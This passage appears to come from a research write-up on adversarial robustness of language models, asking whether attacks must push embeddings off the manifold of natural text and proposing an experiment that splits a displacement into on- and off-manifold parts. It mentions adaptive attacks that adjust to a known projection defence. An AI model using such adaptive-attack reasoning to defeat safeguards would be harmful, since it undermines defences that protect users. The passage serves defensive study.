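Attacks can succeed using only likely text, and ordinary rewording can also change a model's answers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B solved 45.8% of the maths problems on average, with a spread of 7.2 points between versions of the instructions. If the manifold is the set of natural texts, leaving it is not necessary for failure. Leaving the manifold in a later layer might still be necessary, because a likely text can have unusual contextual embeddings.

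A defence that detects unlikely text or projects vectors back towards natural ones may stop a fixed set of attacks, but this does not establish that leaving the manifold is necessary for failure. The defence might still fail under adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows how it works and adjusts to it. Researchers running an adaptive attack on a projection defence could also record where the successful texts' vectors end up. If some lie close to the manifold, that would suggest that text can cause failure without leaving it.

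### An experiment that could separate cause from correlation

None of these studies changed the off-manifold part of a real edit while holding the rest fixed. The closest is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues on misspelled maths problems. They ran each model on the misspelled text but restored the clean text's attention pattern, its embeddings, or both. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each intervention recovered, with negative numbers where it lowered accuracy further.

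| Restored | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% |
| Embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% |

Directing attention to the right places seems to hurt when those places still hold the wrong tokens. The estimates are imprecise because each condition had only 100 problems, and restoring embeddings alone had an effect clearly different from zero only in Llama. A fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, lost too little accuracy to give useful percentages. The design still shows how to test two possible causes separately and together. But restoring a clean embedding removes the whole displacement, including any movement along the manifold.

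A similar experiment could divide the displacement instead. Let $h$ be the original text's vectors at some layer, $\Delta$ their displacement after an edit, and $P$ the projection onto the tangent directions at each position. The remaining layers can then process four versions:

$$h,\qquad h+P\Delta,\qquad h+(I-P)\Delta,\qquad h+\Delta.$$

The middle two contain only the on-manifold part and only the off-manifold part, respectively. Researchers would need to make the change at every affected position, because otherwise later layers could recover the missing part from a neighbouring token. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) makes a simpler division of this kind, adding noise either parallel or perpendicular to an embedding.

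If the off-manifold part causes the failure, the model should answer correctly at $h+P\Delta$ and fail at $h+(I-P)\Delta$. If movement along the surface causes it, the results should be reversed. The failure may also need both parts. In the swap from "good" to "fine", the on-manifold part raised the predicted loss by 0.3 and the off-manifold part by 0.4. If the answer changes only when the loss has risen by 0.5, neither part is enough alone, even though their effects just add. Recording the model's scores as well as its answers would distinguish this case from one in which the two parts reinforce each other.

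The edits themselves need to match in number, size and meaning. Size is difficult to match because, if two displacements have the same length, the one with the larger off-manifold part must have the smaller on-manifold part. For example, two displacements of length 5 could have off-manifold parts of 4 and 3 and on-manifold parts of 3 and 4, so a difference in failure rates could come from either part. A better design would match the length of the swaps at the input and the on-manifold part at the layer under study, and let only the off-manifold part vary at that layer. A second set of pairs, with equal off-manifold parts and different on-manifold parts, would show whether any extra movement does the same harm. Human readers would have to confirm that the paired edits preserve meaning equally well, and the replacement words should be equally common. Random synonym swaps, which Nguyen and Luu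 used as a control, do not ensure any of this.

Removing a component can also create an unnatural vector, because a tangent step from a curved surface ends off the surface. Researchers should check the projection error of $h+P\Delta$ against that of unseen natural texts. They should also try removing a random component of the same length, because any reduction in the displacement might restore the answer. Repeating the test at several layers well before the output would show whether the off-manifold part causes harm before the model's answer is determined.

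The experiment would need more than the 100 texts per condition that Zhu and colleagues used. Suppose 40% of edits with a large off-manifold part fooled the model, compared with 30% of edits with a small one. A simple comparison would need about 350 edits in each group to detect that difference four times out of five.
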